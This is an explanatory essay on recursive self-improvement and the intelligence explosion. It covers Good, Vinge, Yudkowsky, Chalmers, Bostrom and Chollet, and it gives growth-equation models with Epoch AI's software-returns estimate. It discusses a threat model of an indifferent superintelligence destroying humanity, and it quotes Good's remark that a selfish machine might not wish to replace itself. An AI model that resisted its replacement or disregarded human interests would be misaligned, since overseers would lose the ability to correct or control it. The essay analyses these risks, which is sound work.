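# Recursive self-improvement, superintelligence and harm done through indifference

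## What is recursive self-improvement, and what is claimed about it?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which in turn help to build still better ones. The best-known statement of the idea comes from I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He reasoned that such a machine could design better machines than people can, because designing machines is an intellectual activity. He argued that this would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind, so the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make.

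Good attached a condition to that last remark, that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Quotations of the passage often stop just before this condition, which is a pity because it introduced the worry about control to the subject. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), which lists definitions from 28 publications, opens with one of these shortened quotations.

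*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) traces the idea back before Good to Turing, who predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". Good had already sketched the mechanism in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). People would build a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby, educate it, teach it how it works, and then ask it to design a larger and more economical one. By "explosive" he meant progress far faster than in any science before, though this definition doesn't specify a rate. He guessed 1978 for the date. He also accepted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought this unlikely.

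In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge used the word "Singularity" for the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, after which existing ways of predicting the future would stop working. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it could come through AI, computer networks, close links between people and computers, or biology. He also thought Good had seen the runaway clearly but had not followed up its most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would be no more a tool of humankind than humans are the tools of rabbits.

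Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute (a non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), turned the idea into a design in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001). He described a "seed AI", a program built from the start to understand and improve itself recursively. It could inspect and rewrite its own workings, and would not need human help once it got going. He thought a very rapid rise to superhuman ability was the most likely course, and he advised designers to plan for one that took weeks or hours.

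### How developers make an AI model

Today's leading systems came about differently. A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of an enormous collection of numbers and a fairly short program that specifies how to combine them. The numbers start out random. In the first stage of training, software gives the network a stretch of text, has it guess the next word or word fragment, compares the guess with the real one, and adjusts the numbers slightly to make the guess better. After a vast number of these corrections, the network predicts text well and has picked up grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning. In later stages, the model attempts tasks, such as programming problems with checkable answers, and the training software strengthens whatever led to success. The result is a file of numbers that a company can copy and run on as many chips as it can get.

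Each part of this can be improved. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train models, run them and test research ideas. Algorithms are the structure of the network, the rule for correcting it and the method for scoring its attempts. Data is the text, code and practice tasks that models learn from. Experiments are also a part, though outsiders tend to overlook them. Researchers usually can't work out whether a change will help without testing it, so they try it on a small model, keep it if it works, and check whether it still works on a bigger one. Software efficiency is the amount of ability that a given amount of compute yields, and better algorithms increase it.

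Skilled people do most of this work at a keyboard. An AI system that could do it as well as they do could take over some or all of the work of building its successor.

### Three loops

There is more than one way for AI to feed back into AI, and they run at different speeds.

In the software loop, AI systems find better algorithms or training data, and the next model makes better use of existing chips. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, whom Cunningham quotes, describe the pure case, in which AI researchers on a fixed stock of compute improve their own algorithms, the same chips can then run more AI researchers, and these make further improvements. Each cycle takes only as long as the research and training, because it requires no construction.

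In the chip-design loop, AI systems help engineers design chips that do more calculations per second or per unit of energy. Each round of this loop includes manufacturing, because a new design has no effect until a factory makes the chips. The last loop, chip production, means making more chips of any design. AI could help build and run the factories and power stations. It could also earn money that companies then spend on hardware. This is an example of what Tom Davidson and colleagues, also in Cunningham's list, call an economic feedback loop, in which higher output frees resources for producing still more output. Chip production is ordinarily the slowest loop because of the construction involved, but it can continue without any new ideas.

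Earlier authors did not always have the same loop in mind. Good's example of a machine improving itself was one that became larger. Vinge based his predicted dates mainly on the trend in computer hardware. Much of the recent argument is about software, because that loop could conceivably repeat several times in a year. Even if it cannot, the two slower loops can matter a great deal.

### What "self" means, and how much AI has to do

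The word "self" in "recursive self-improvement" is imprecise. When one model helps write the training code for the next, the first model does not change, and the company eventually retires it. The improvement is in the line of models, or in the whole enterprise of people, models and chips that produces them. Good noticed the difference between a machine improving itself and designing a better successor. He wrote that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself by designing a much better one, and proposed letting it improve itself instead.

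Computer scientists have dreamed of self-improving software since their field began, as Yampolskiy (2015) notes in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*. Self-improvement is recursive only if it increases the ability that produced the improvement, and many programs improve themselves without doing this. A chess program that plays millions of games against itself gets better at chess but not at designing chess programs, so its progress doesn't speed up the next round of progress.

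AI companies disagree about how much of the work an AI must do before the term applies. According to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), some count any feedback from AI into the improvement of models, while others count only AI that works towards that goal with full autonomy. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, calls the broad version "prosaic" and the narrow one "maximalist", though his prosaic version requires that the speed-up in a laboratory's productivity compounds. Whether recursive self-improvement has already started depends on the definition. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Fortune, that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. Clark and his Anthropic colleague Marina Favaro reserve the term for a system that designs and develops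 its own successor unaided, and wrote in June 2026 that "we are not there yet".

There is a wide range between partial help and full automation. Ajeya Cotra, another author in Cunningham's list, divides it up by asking what would happen if the humans or the AI were removed. A field reaches "adequacy" when AI could just barely keep it going without any humans. It reaches "parity" when removing the AI would slow progress more than removing all the humans would. It reaches "supremacy" when removing the humans would raise productivity. AI research could remain between adequacy and supremacy for a long time, with people still useful but no longer necessary.

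### Human level, superintelligence and takeoff

Human-level AI is AI that does intellectual work, including AI research, about as well as skilled people do. The term fits real systems imperfectly, because they are far ahead of people at some tasks and behind them at others. Recursive self-improvement requires skill at AI research, so a system that was worse than people at other tasks, such as writing novels, could still start the process. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that surpasses every human at every intellectual activity, but his argument relies only on its ability to design machines.

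A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all domains. The philosopher David Chalmers, in a 2010 paper that Cunningham quotes, suggests that it would be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Greater speed alone might not be enough. Vinge used "weak superhumanity" for a mind like a human one that merely runs much faster, and "strong superhumanity" for one that is better in kind. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog time, would ever arrive at a human insight. But a weakly superhuman system could do many years' worth of AI research in one calendar year, and that research might produce a strongly superhuman system.

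Takeoff is the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence. A fast takeoff takes less than a year, though writers draw the line between fast and slow in different places. In 2001, Yudkowsky counted "months or years" as slow. In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year. Robin Hanson, an economist, estimated in 2008 that the world economy was doubling about every 15 years. Christiano's slow takeoff would therefore still be an unprecedented economic upheaval.

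### The process and the explosion

An intelligence explosion is one possible outcome of recursive self-improvement, in which the gains compound into very rapid growth in ability. Definitions of the explosion tend to describe the result and leave the cause a little open. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) describe a chain of events by which human-level AI leads "fairly rapidly" to systems far beyond humanity as a whole. AI Impacts' *Glossary of AI Risk Terminology and common AI terms* describes an AI rising rapidly from modest to superhuman ability, "usually imagined" as a result of recursive self-improvement.

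Recursive self-improvement can happen without an intelligence explosion, so evidence that AI is helping to build AI does not settle whether an explosion will follow. Suppose one model makes AI research 20 percent faster, its successor adds another 10 percentage points, the next adds 5, and so on, with each gain half the size of the one before. Each model helps to build a better one and the loop never stops, but research never becomes even 40 percent faster than it was at the start. If each gain were larger than the last, research would keep speeding up without limit. Which happens depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find, compared with how much each one helps in finding the next. Davidson and colleagues give much the same condition for the whole economy, where growth becomes explosive if the feedback loops together overcome diminishing returns.

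### Two claims

The first claim is that an AI able to improve AI design could go quickly from human-level to far-superhuman ability. Supporting this claim requires arguing both that improvement would continue past the human level and that it would do so fast.

The second claim is that such a system could destroy what humans value without malice, because it is indifferent to human interests, meaning that it gives them no weight, for or against, in choosing what to do. Yudkowsky retells a story he recalls hearing from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which an AI assigned to solve a famous mathematical problem turns all the matter in the solar system into computers, killing humanity in the process.

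People often present the two as a single prediction. They are separate, and each could be true without the other.

In 2001 Yudkowsky expected an extremely rapid takeoff, and he wrote a guide of nearly book length on how to make an AI that would still be benevolent afterwards. If such a design had worked, the claim about speed would have been true without the claim about indifference. Good was also hopeful, and his 1965 paper opens with the statement that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

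A superintelligence that develops slowly could still be indifferent to human interests. The *Superintelligence FAQ* imagines a gradual takeoff in which some people remain smarter than the machines for fifty years after AI reaches the average human level. These people can work with the machines as equals, test them and reprogram them, which is a much more comfortable position than a fast takeoff would allow. But if the tests missed a problem, or companies found it and shipped the systems anyway, the resulting superintelligence could be as powerful as one that took a week to arrive, and could give human interests as little weight.

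Evidence about speed is also mostly separate from evidence about indifference. How fast research gets harder, how many experiments the available chips allow and how long a training run takes all affect speed, but they reveal very little about what a system would do with its abilities. The goals a system acquires in training affect whether it is indifferent to people, however fast it improves. The two claims are connected in one way, because speed affects how much time people have to fix mistakes. Yudkowsky told designers to assume, among other things, that the first version to pass the human level must contain no unrecoverable errors. That is a reasonable demand if takeoff lasts for hours, but over decades people could hope to find and correct some of their mistakes.

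## Why would a self-improving machine not stop at human level?

People care about the human level because machines begin to compete with them there, but nothing about the process of improving a machine obviously changes at that point. The claim that improvement would continue past it still needs an argument, and Good's was only a few sentences long. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restated it as a list of premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion can say which premise is false.

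He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for superintelligence. The argument goes like this:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

In Chalmers's argument, "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, though he thinks "within years" would also be reasonable. Someone could therefore accept the whole argument and still expect a takeoff that lasts far longer than a year.

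He also adds "absent defeaters" to every line. A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban, or lack of interest. He thinks the most likely defeaters concern motivation. People might decide not to build AI+, or an AI+ might work out that creating a successor is not in its interest. When a government ban came up in a discussion at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the United States would not try to prevent AI+, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first.

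Shortages of energy or money count as defeaters too. Chalmers admits that the line is blurry between lacking the resources to build a better machine and lacking the ability. If a shortage of chips is a defeater, the argument stays sound however much the shortage slows progress, but it also becomes less useful for prediction.

### From human level to slightly above it

Chalmers gives two reasons for the premise that there will be AI. First, the brain is a machine, and people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, ought to be able to do it faster. He measures intelligence purely by behaviour, so the argument doesn't depend on whether the machine is conscious. A critic could reply that the mind depends on some non-physical process that nobody can reproduce,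 or that evolution had extraordinary luck.

The step from AI to AI+ works if people build the AI with what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction is not obviously extendible, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain neuron by neuron is not obviously extendible either, because a more accurate copy is still a copy of the same brain. Machine learning, which produced today's models, is a better candidate, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer.

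Someone who rejects this step has to explain why it fails at the human level. Perhaps humans are about as intelligent as anything can be, or there is no easy path from human intelligence to anything higher. Perhaps people can build machines as intelligent as themselves but no more so. These explanations are all possible, but it would be quite a coincidence if evolution had recently reached the limit of intelligence.

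### The premise that Good left out

Good's reasoning supports one step beyond AI+. People designed the first AI+, so if it designs better than they do, it could design something better than itself. The same reasoning applies to the next machine, and so on, but Good gave no reason to expect the steps to stay large.

Chalmers calls the missing premise the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Suppose the first AI+ is 10 percent more intelligent than its designers. If the thesis holds, it can design a machine 10 percent more intelligent than itself, and that machine can do the same. A hundredfold increase then takes 49 generations. If each gain were only half the one before, the machines would pass human level, but improvement would level off at about 21 percent above the original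 designers.

The thesis only has to hold for one type of machine that people can build, over enough generations to reach superintelligence. Chalmers finds that plausible, because small differences in ability can make large differences in what people design. His example is the gap between Turing, who designed a computer, and an average person, who designed nothing important. This one example is weak evidence, though, because most people as able as Turing did not invent the computer either. Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, and Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that the growth assumptions are scientifically implausible.

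### Bostrom's formula

The philosopher Nick Bostrom approached the same problem through effort and difficulty in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 6*, a summary of the relevant chapter, gives his formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system smarter. Grace notes that the formula is true by definition. How quickly the system gets smarter therefore depends on how these two quantities change.

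Bostrom expects optimisation power, the effort that goes into improving the system, to rise sharply. At first, human researchers supply this effort. A machine near the human level attracts interest and investment, so more people work on it. The system then reaches what he calls the crossover, beyond which its own work drives most of its further improvement. After that, each gain in intelligence adds to the effort behind the next gain.

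Useful tools can be very far from crossover. Grace imagines that Google makes its search engine 10 percent faster to use. Google's own staff search the web, so the improvement helps them make the next one. But if searching takes up 0.5 percent of their working hours, they save only 0.05 percent of their time. The next improvement then arrives 1.0005 times as fast, so the feedback loop hardly matters. If Google's products did nearly everything its employees now do for themselves, a 10 percent improvement would make them almost 10 percent more productive.

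Bostrom also thinks that recalcitrance could be low around the human level. One last insight might make everything else work, the machine might read the whole internet and learn a great deal at once, or its owners might buy more hardware. In the discussion beneath Grace's summary, one commenter asks why a machine would reach the human level without having already used these resources. This is a good objection, and current practice supports it. Companies now train models on enormous amounts of text from the start, so a human-level successor will already have read much of the internet.

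Bostrom concludes that the transition to superintelligence will probably take between minutes and years, though he does not rule out decades or longer. Grace does not think the argument holds. She considers the most controversial step to be the assumption that a high ratio of effort to difficulty leads either to explosive growth or quickly to crossover.

The formula also allows recalcitrance to rise. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2017) works through a case in which recalcitrance and effort both increase in proportion to intelligence. They roughly cancel, so intelligence grows at a steady pace with no explosion. Benthall says that Bostrom never mentions rising recalcitrance, but this seems to conflict with Grace's summary, in which Bostrom expects it for several other routes to greater intelligence, such as drugs and public health. In Benthall's example, the machine still passes human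 level and keeps going, because it gains the same amount every year. Showing that improvement would stop takes much stronger assumptions than showing that there would be no explosion.

### Returns on thinking

An AI can use its thinking to get larger or faster hardware, or to find better algorithms, and these let it do more thinking. The central quantity is how much more, which Yudkowsky (2013) called "returns on cognitive reinvestment" in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*.

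He illustrates this with the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, while warning that minds are not uranium. In a chain reaction, k is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. If k is below 1, the reaction dies away, and if it is above 1, the number of neutrons grows exponentially. In Chicago k was 1.0006 and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. It took that long only because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons are released late. If the neutrons released immediately had given the same k on their own, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. So the delay before a return arrives can matter as much as its size.

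Yudkowsky then describes what different returns would mean for AI. If they are well below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle". Many problems in computer science need exponentially more computing for linear gains in performance, so an AI that invests w units of work might get back only the logarithm of w. An investment of 1,000 units would return 6.908 (using natural logarithms). Reinvesting that would raise the return to only 6.915, and further rounds would barely change it. In this case, engineers could build a machine as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, but millions of them would achieve only slightly more than one. This is probably the clearest account of how machines might reach the human level and stay near it.

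If returns are slightly above 1, the result is an "intelligence combustion". The world economy already consists of intelligent agents who reinvest what they discover, and it grows exponentially but not explosively. AI would raise the growth rate gradually as it took over more of the work. If returns are well above 1 and come quickly, the result is an intelligence explosion.

Yudkowsky's main evidence that self-improvement would not fizzle out is human evolution. Going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, which suggests that each gain in intelligence is not exponentially harder than the last. He adds that people have never been able to use discoveries such as farming, science and computers to make their own neurons faster, whereas an AI could use its discoveries to improve the machinery it thinks with.

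He calls the evolutionary comparison incredibly oversimplified, and he presents the size of the returns as an open problem. The comparison also covers only the development of intelligence up to human level. It suggests that there was no barrier just below that level, which makes a barrier just above it less likely, but it provides little evidence about what happens far beyond that.

### The room above humans

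There are fairly concrete reasons to think machines can go well beyond human ability, many of which Bostrom lists in the chapter that Grace summarises in *Superintelligence 5*. Electronic components are about ten million times faster than neurons and can communicate about two million times faster. A computer can fill a building, while a brain has to fit inside a skull. People can edit software, copy it as often as they like, and perhaps let the copies share memories.

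The speed figures compare parts of computers with parts of brains. A computer may need a huge number of operations to do what a brain does in one step, so a machine wouldn't necessarily think millions of times faster than a person. But thinking at even ten times a researcher's speed would be enough for what Vinge called weak superhumanity.

Copying may matter even more, because once one copy of a program has learned a skill, every other copy can have it. Educating a human scientist takes more than twenty years, and each new scientist has to start from nothing. Many copies are not quite as good as one fast machine, because they have to divide the work and communicate. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. One person working at ten times normal speed would find it ten times faster, but ten people searching at once would find it only a bit faster than one.

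A machine that could think only as well as a good researcher would still be far more capable than the researcher, because it would work faster, remember more and run as thousands of copies. A machine may never be exactly at human level, because by the time its weakest important skill catches up with ours, its other skills will probably be well ahead.

### What happened in Go

Programs passed the human level at the board game Go and kept improving. People had built up a vast store of knowledge about the game, and young players learned it from masters instead of working it out for themselves. AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, started with a large collection of human games. Less than two years later came AlphaGo Zero, which had a simpler design and used no human games. It learned by playing against itself, and within three days it was far better than any human. Yudkowsky gives this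 account in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

The case disproves the intuitive rule that the best humans in a well-studied field must be near the limit of what is possible. It also shows that a program can keep improving after it runs out of human knowledge to learn from. It is reasonable to worry that models that start by imitating human text will get stuck at that point.

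Go is only one game, with fixed rules, and a computer can quickly play millions of games and know for certain who won each of them. Most scientific questions can't be settled this way. A chemist, for example, has to run experiments to find out whether a drug works. AI research is somewhere in between, because a program can check whether code runs or a test score rises, but the larger experiments use a lot of chips and time. AlphaGo Zero also wasn't an example of recursive self-improvement, as Yudkowsky agrees. So Go is good evidence that the human level is not a natural stopping point, but only weak evidence about how easily machines will pass it in other fields.

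### Chollet's objection

In his well-known essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), François Chollet, who created the neural-network software Keras, argues that intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing, an environment and a culture, so it cannot simply be turned up inside a brain. A gifted person born ten thousand years ago would have learned a language of fewer than 5,000 words and never have seen writing. Very little of the difference between that person and a modern physicist is in the brain. In *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018), Jebari and Lundborg similarly distinguish intelligence, an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", the wider ability to solve problems using things such as tools.

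If most human ability is in our tools and institutions, then improving a single mind improves only one part of a large system, and some other part soon becomes the bottleneck. Chollet compares it to speeding up the conveyor belt in a factory. He also points out that science is already a self-improving system. Scientists use their discoveries to make better instruments and computers, which help them discover more. Yet in his judgement physics made about as much progress between 1900 and 1950 as between 1950 and 2000. As knowledge grows, researchers need longer training and work in narrower fields, which offsets the gains.

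This argument is serious, but it allows for machines that surpass the human level. In a passage quoted in the MIRI reply, Chollet says that civilisation may eventually produce artificial brains more intelligent than any single human. He denies that such a machine could then build a better one by itself, because no individual human could do so either. In Chalmers's terms, he accepts AI+ but denies that it would take over the work of creating AI++.

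Yudkowsky's main answer is that much of this argument would also have applied to chimpanzees. Their intelligence depends on their environment too, and no chimpanzee has built a rocket, but it would have been wrong to conclude that no animal with a better brain could build one. He gives a similar answer to the point that people with very high IQs do not take over the world, which is that all humans have roughly the same brain. Von Neumann's was not a hundred times larger than average or ten thousand times faster, so we can learn little from his career about what a mind that much larger or faster could do.

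The MIRI reply addresses the need for a whole civilisation with the example of a chess game that Garry Kasparov won against thousands of people, who agreed on their moves in an online forum with the help of four chess masters. Human minds do not combine very well, partly because speech connects them so slowly, so a machine may be able to beat a thousand people without having their combined brainpower.

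He is less convincing about the pace of science. He broadly agrees that progress has recently been steady and attributes this to human bureaucracies getting in their own way, but he doesn't try to prove it. He also replies that the world economy grows exponentially, so self-improving systems clearly can. That's true, but it grows by a few percent a year, which is what he called combustion in his 2013 paper. If science and the economy are the right precedents, they suggest that self-improvement would continue past the human level without exploding.

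Chollet and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about how much AI research would gain from faster thinking. Chollet says that brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers who think a thousand times faster but still run their experiments on ordinary computers. He guesses that progress might be 50 times faster, with the rest of the speed lost in waiting for the computers. He also guesses that making the computers a thousand times faster, but not the researchers, would speed up progress by at most a factor of five. These are only guesses, but it would be very surprising if thinking a thousand times faster didn't speed up progress at all.

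### Is ability one quantity?

The premises assume that any system can be placed on a single scale of intelligence, much as people can be ranked by height. An article from IEET, a think tank, criticizes Chalmers for refusing to define AI, AI+ or AI++ when he presented the argument in a talk. The published paper does define them, but the definitions depend on the same assumption.

Chollet denies that general intelligence exists, and he cites the "no free lunch" theorem. It states that no method of solving problems beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. The MIRI reply explains why the theorem matters less than it seems to. Suppose you are guessing the tosses of a coin that may be biased. Laplace's rule puts the chance of heads after M heads and N tails at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), which is 5/6 after four heads and no tails. The rule works for a coin with any bias, so it is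 more general than a rule that always expects 73 percent heads. But if the tosses go heads, tails, tails, heads, tails, tails, a person soon sees the pattern, while Laplace's rule only converges on a one-third chance of heads. All these methods would do equally badly in a world with no patterns, but our world has many, so some minds are more general than others.

That still doesn't give us a single number, but Chalmers shows that the argument can do without one. It needs some ability, perhaps skill at programming, such that machines with more of it can build machines with proportionately more again. It also needs other abilities we care about, such as skill at science or at winning wars, to increase along with it. Otherwise, programming ability could explode while machines got no better at many other things.

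Chalmers calls the strength of these connections an open question. He adds that the link can be indirect, since a machine with no talent for biology might be very good at building another machine that has it. This seems right, but the indirect route takes longer, and the second machine will need biological data that the first can't produce by reasoning alone.

### Limits on any intellect

Benthall treats intelligence as largely a matter of prediction and asks how a machine could get better at it without outside help. His starting point is Bayes' rule, which tells you how much to believe a hypothesis H after you see data D:

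P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H) / P(D)

A machine could update its beliefs more accurately, but only until its calculations were exact. It could calculate faster, but only up to the speed of its hardware. It could start with better prior beliefs, P(H), but without new evidence it would have no intelligent way to choose them. It could also collect better data, but that requires dealing with the outside world. Benthall concludes that a machine improving only its own algorithms would soon be unable to improve much further.

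These limits are real, but they apply to a machine that gets no new chips or data, and AI companies keep supplying their systems with both. The limits may also be well above human level, since the argument gives no reason to think that human thinking is close to perfect accuracy or the best possible speed.

The need for data is harder to get around. If a coin lands heads 73 percent of the time and the tosses are otherwise random, Laplace's rule will give a close estimate of that figure after a couple of hundred tosses. From then on, a superintelligence could predict the tosses hardly any better. But if the tosses repeat a pattern such as heads, heads, tails, someone who sees it can guess right every time, compared with two times in three for someone who knows only the proportions. How much a superintelligence could achieve depends on how much of the world follows patterns and how much is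 random, which nobody knows. People who looked at the night sky before Newton would probably have underestimated how much of its behavior followed a pattern.

Experiments take time as well. The writer Kevin Kelly, whose objection Grace mentions, argues that faster thinking would not speed up progress much because slower processes would hold it back. A cleverer scientist can choose better experiments and learn more from each one, so she needs fewer of them, but she still has to wait for cells to grow. Experiments in AI research run on computers, so the delays are shorter, but they do not disappear.

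### Which premises survive

These objections do little to weaken the premise that AI would lead to AI+. Chollet accepts that machines may one day surpass any individual human, the limits Benthall describes are not at human level, and speed and copying would make a machine superhuman even if its thoughts were no better than ours.

The step from AI+ to AI++ is less certain. Machines would probably go on improving for some time after they passed us, because even steady, unspectacular progress would be enough. But they would get as far above us as we are above mice only if the gains didn't shrink too quickly and the abilities that grew included the ones that matter. Neither Good nor Chalmers proved that these conditions would be met, and the analogies with chimpanzees and Go can't prove it either.

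The claim "soon after" has the least support. Chalmers defends it by adding that AI+ would run on much faster hardware than our brains, but faster hardware would speed up only the thinking parts of the work.

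## How fast could the loop run in theory?

"Soon after" is a claim about a rate, so economists and AI researchers have tried to write it as an equation. Their models are simple and can't give a date, but they can show which quantities determine whether the loop speeds up or slows down. Researchers have tried to measure some of these quantities.

### A basic growth equation

Let A stand for the ability of an AI system, however we choose to measure it. If AI systems do the work of improving AI, the speed at which A rises should depend on how high A already is. The philosopher Toby Ord sets out the usual way of writing this, and a good deal of what is wrong with it, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026):

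dA/dt = kA^r

The left side is how fast A is rising at a given moment. On the right, k is a constant that sets the general pace, and the growth exponent r determines how strongly present ability affects the speed of improvement.

If r is 0, ability doesn't affect the speed, and A grows in a straight line. If r is 1/2, A grows with the square of time, which is faster than a straight line but slower than exponential growth. If r is 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. If r is negative, each gain slows the next, and A grows more slowly than a straight line.

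When r is above 1, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. For example, if r = 2, k = 1 and A starts at 2, with time in years, A passes 10 after 0.4 years, 100 after 0.49 years and 1,000 after 0.499 years, and it grows without limit as time approaches half a year. On a graph, the curve climbs towards a vertical line that it never crosses. Mathematicians call this line a vertical asymptote and the point in time a singularity.

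Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real AI system to become infinitely capable on a particular date. The mathematical model will stop matching reality before then. It can still be useful, just as exponential growth describes bacteria in a dish well until the food runs out. A curve with an asymptote might fit for only a couple of years and still cover a thousandfold rise in ability.

### Where the exponent comes from

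The basic equation does not say what r is. To get at that, recent authors borrow a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

In Jones's model, A is the level of technology, which in the AI version means software efficiency. L is the amount of research labour, and δ (delta) is how productive each researcher is.

λ (lambda) allows for researchers getting in each other's way. Two teams may chase the same idea, and large groups spend more of their time on meetings. A λ of 1 would mean that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. With λ = 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only 2^0.6, or about 1.52, times as fast.

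β (beta) allows for ideas getting harder to find as people use up the easy ones. Its effect is easiest to see in percentage growth. With β = 0.4, each time A doubles, the percentage growth that the same researchers can produce falls to about 76 percent of what it was, because 2^−0.4 is about 0.76.

If the number of researchers never changed, a positive β would rule out even exponential growth. Technology has nevertheless grown roughly exponentially for a long time, and Jones's explanation was that the number of people had grown exponentially too. Better technology supported a larger population, which supplied more researchers. Human populations take decades to double, though, and software can be copied in minutes, so the argument changes a lot once the researchers are programs:

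L = CA

Here C is the compute set aside for AI research, and A is how much research labour each unit of compute yields. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Ord finds this step in a 2026 paper by Tom Davidson and colleagues, and notes that the computer scientists Ray Solomonoff and Hans Moravec had made the same move decades earlier. Putting CA in place of L gives:

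dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays fixed, this is the basic equation again, with a growth exponent of 1 + λ − β. λ raises the exponent because better software supplies more researchers, and β lowers it because those researchers face harder problems. Growth is faster than exponential if λ is larger than β.

### Two meanings of r

Writers on this subject use the letter r for different quantities. Ord uses it for the growth exponent. The research organisation Epoch AI uses it for λ/β in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, as do many other authors. Economists call this ratio the returns to research effort, or software returns when the research is on software.

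Software returns are the number of times software efficiency (A) doubles for each doubling of research input. To see why this equals λ/β, suppose a company doubles its research staff. The percentage growth rate of A rises by a factor of 2^λ, but then falls by a factor of 2^β each time A doubles, because the remaining problems are harder. Growth returns to its old rate after λ/β doublings. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, that is 1.5 doublings.

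The growth exponent and software returns both equal 1 when λ = β, and both exceed 1 when λ is larger, so either can be used to tell whether growth speeds up. Otherwise, their values differ. In the example just given, the growth exponent is 1.2 and software returns are 1.5. Putting an estimate of "r = 1.5" into the basic equation as the growth exponent would therefore predict a much faster explosion than the estimate supports.

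Software returns alone do not determine how sharply growth would speed up, either. They are also 1.5 if λ = 0.3 and β = 0.2, but the growth exponent is then only 1.1, and the acceleration is about half as strong.

### Two worked cases

Suppose λ = 0.6, β = 0.4, and the first doubling of software efficiency takes one year. There are then twice as many AI researchers, which would make progress 1.52 times as fast, but harder problems cut that speed to 76 percent of what it would have been. Together, these effects raise the percentage growth rate by about 15 percent, so the next doubling takes 0.87 years. Each later doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before it. The endless series adds up to 1/(1 − 0.87), so the model reaches its asymptote after about 7.7 years.

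If the two numbers are swapped, so that λ = 0.4 and β = 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only 1.32 times as fast, and harder problems multiply that speed by 0.66. The result is 0.87 times the original speed, so each doubling takes about 1.15 times as long as the one before. Improvement never stops, but its percentage rate keeps falling, even though AI is still doing all the research.

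| | Time to 1,000-fold | Time to 1,000,000-fold | Asymptote |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 | 5.8 years | 7.2 years | 7.7 years |
| λ = β | 10 years | 20 years | none |
| λ = 0.4, β = 0.6 | 20 years | 101 years | none |

All of these times scale with the length of the first doubling. If that doubling took three months instead of a year, the asymptote would come after a little under two years.

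In the table, the explosive case doesn't look very explosive for the first several years. It reaches a thousandfold in 5.8 years, compared with ten for plain exponential growth, but most of the increase comes in the final two years. The three cases differ only in whether λ and β are 0.4, 0.6 or equal to each other, which is a small difference for anyone estimating these numbers from real data.

### What the estimates say

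The best data come from Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, whose developers work in the open. They measure how much each improvement raises the program's Elo rating, the standard score for chess strength. Epoch AI used these gains to measure software efficiency by calculating how much extra computing time would have raised the rating by the same amount. It measured research input by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes.

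The resulting estimate of software returns is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The threshold of 1 is slightly more than one standard error away, and a conventional 95 percent range would run from about 0.54 to 1.12. Epoch AI calls this weak evidence against an explosion, if AI research resembles research on chess engines. Another reason for caution is that L in the equation is supposed to be labour, but a count of tests measures experiments at least as much as it measures thinking.

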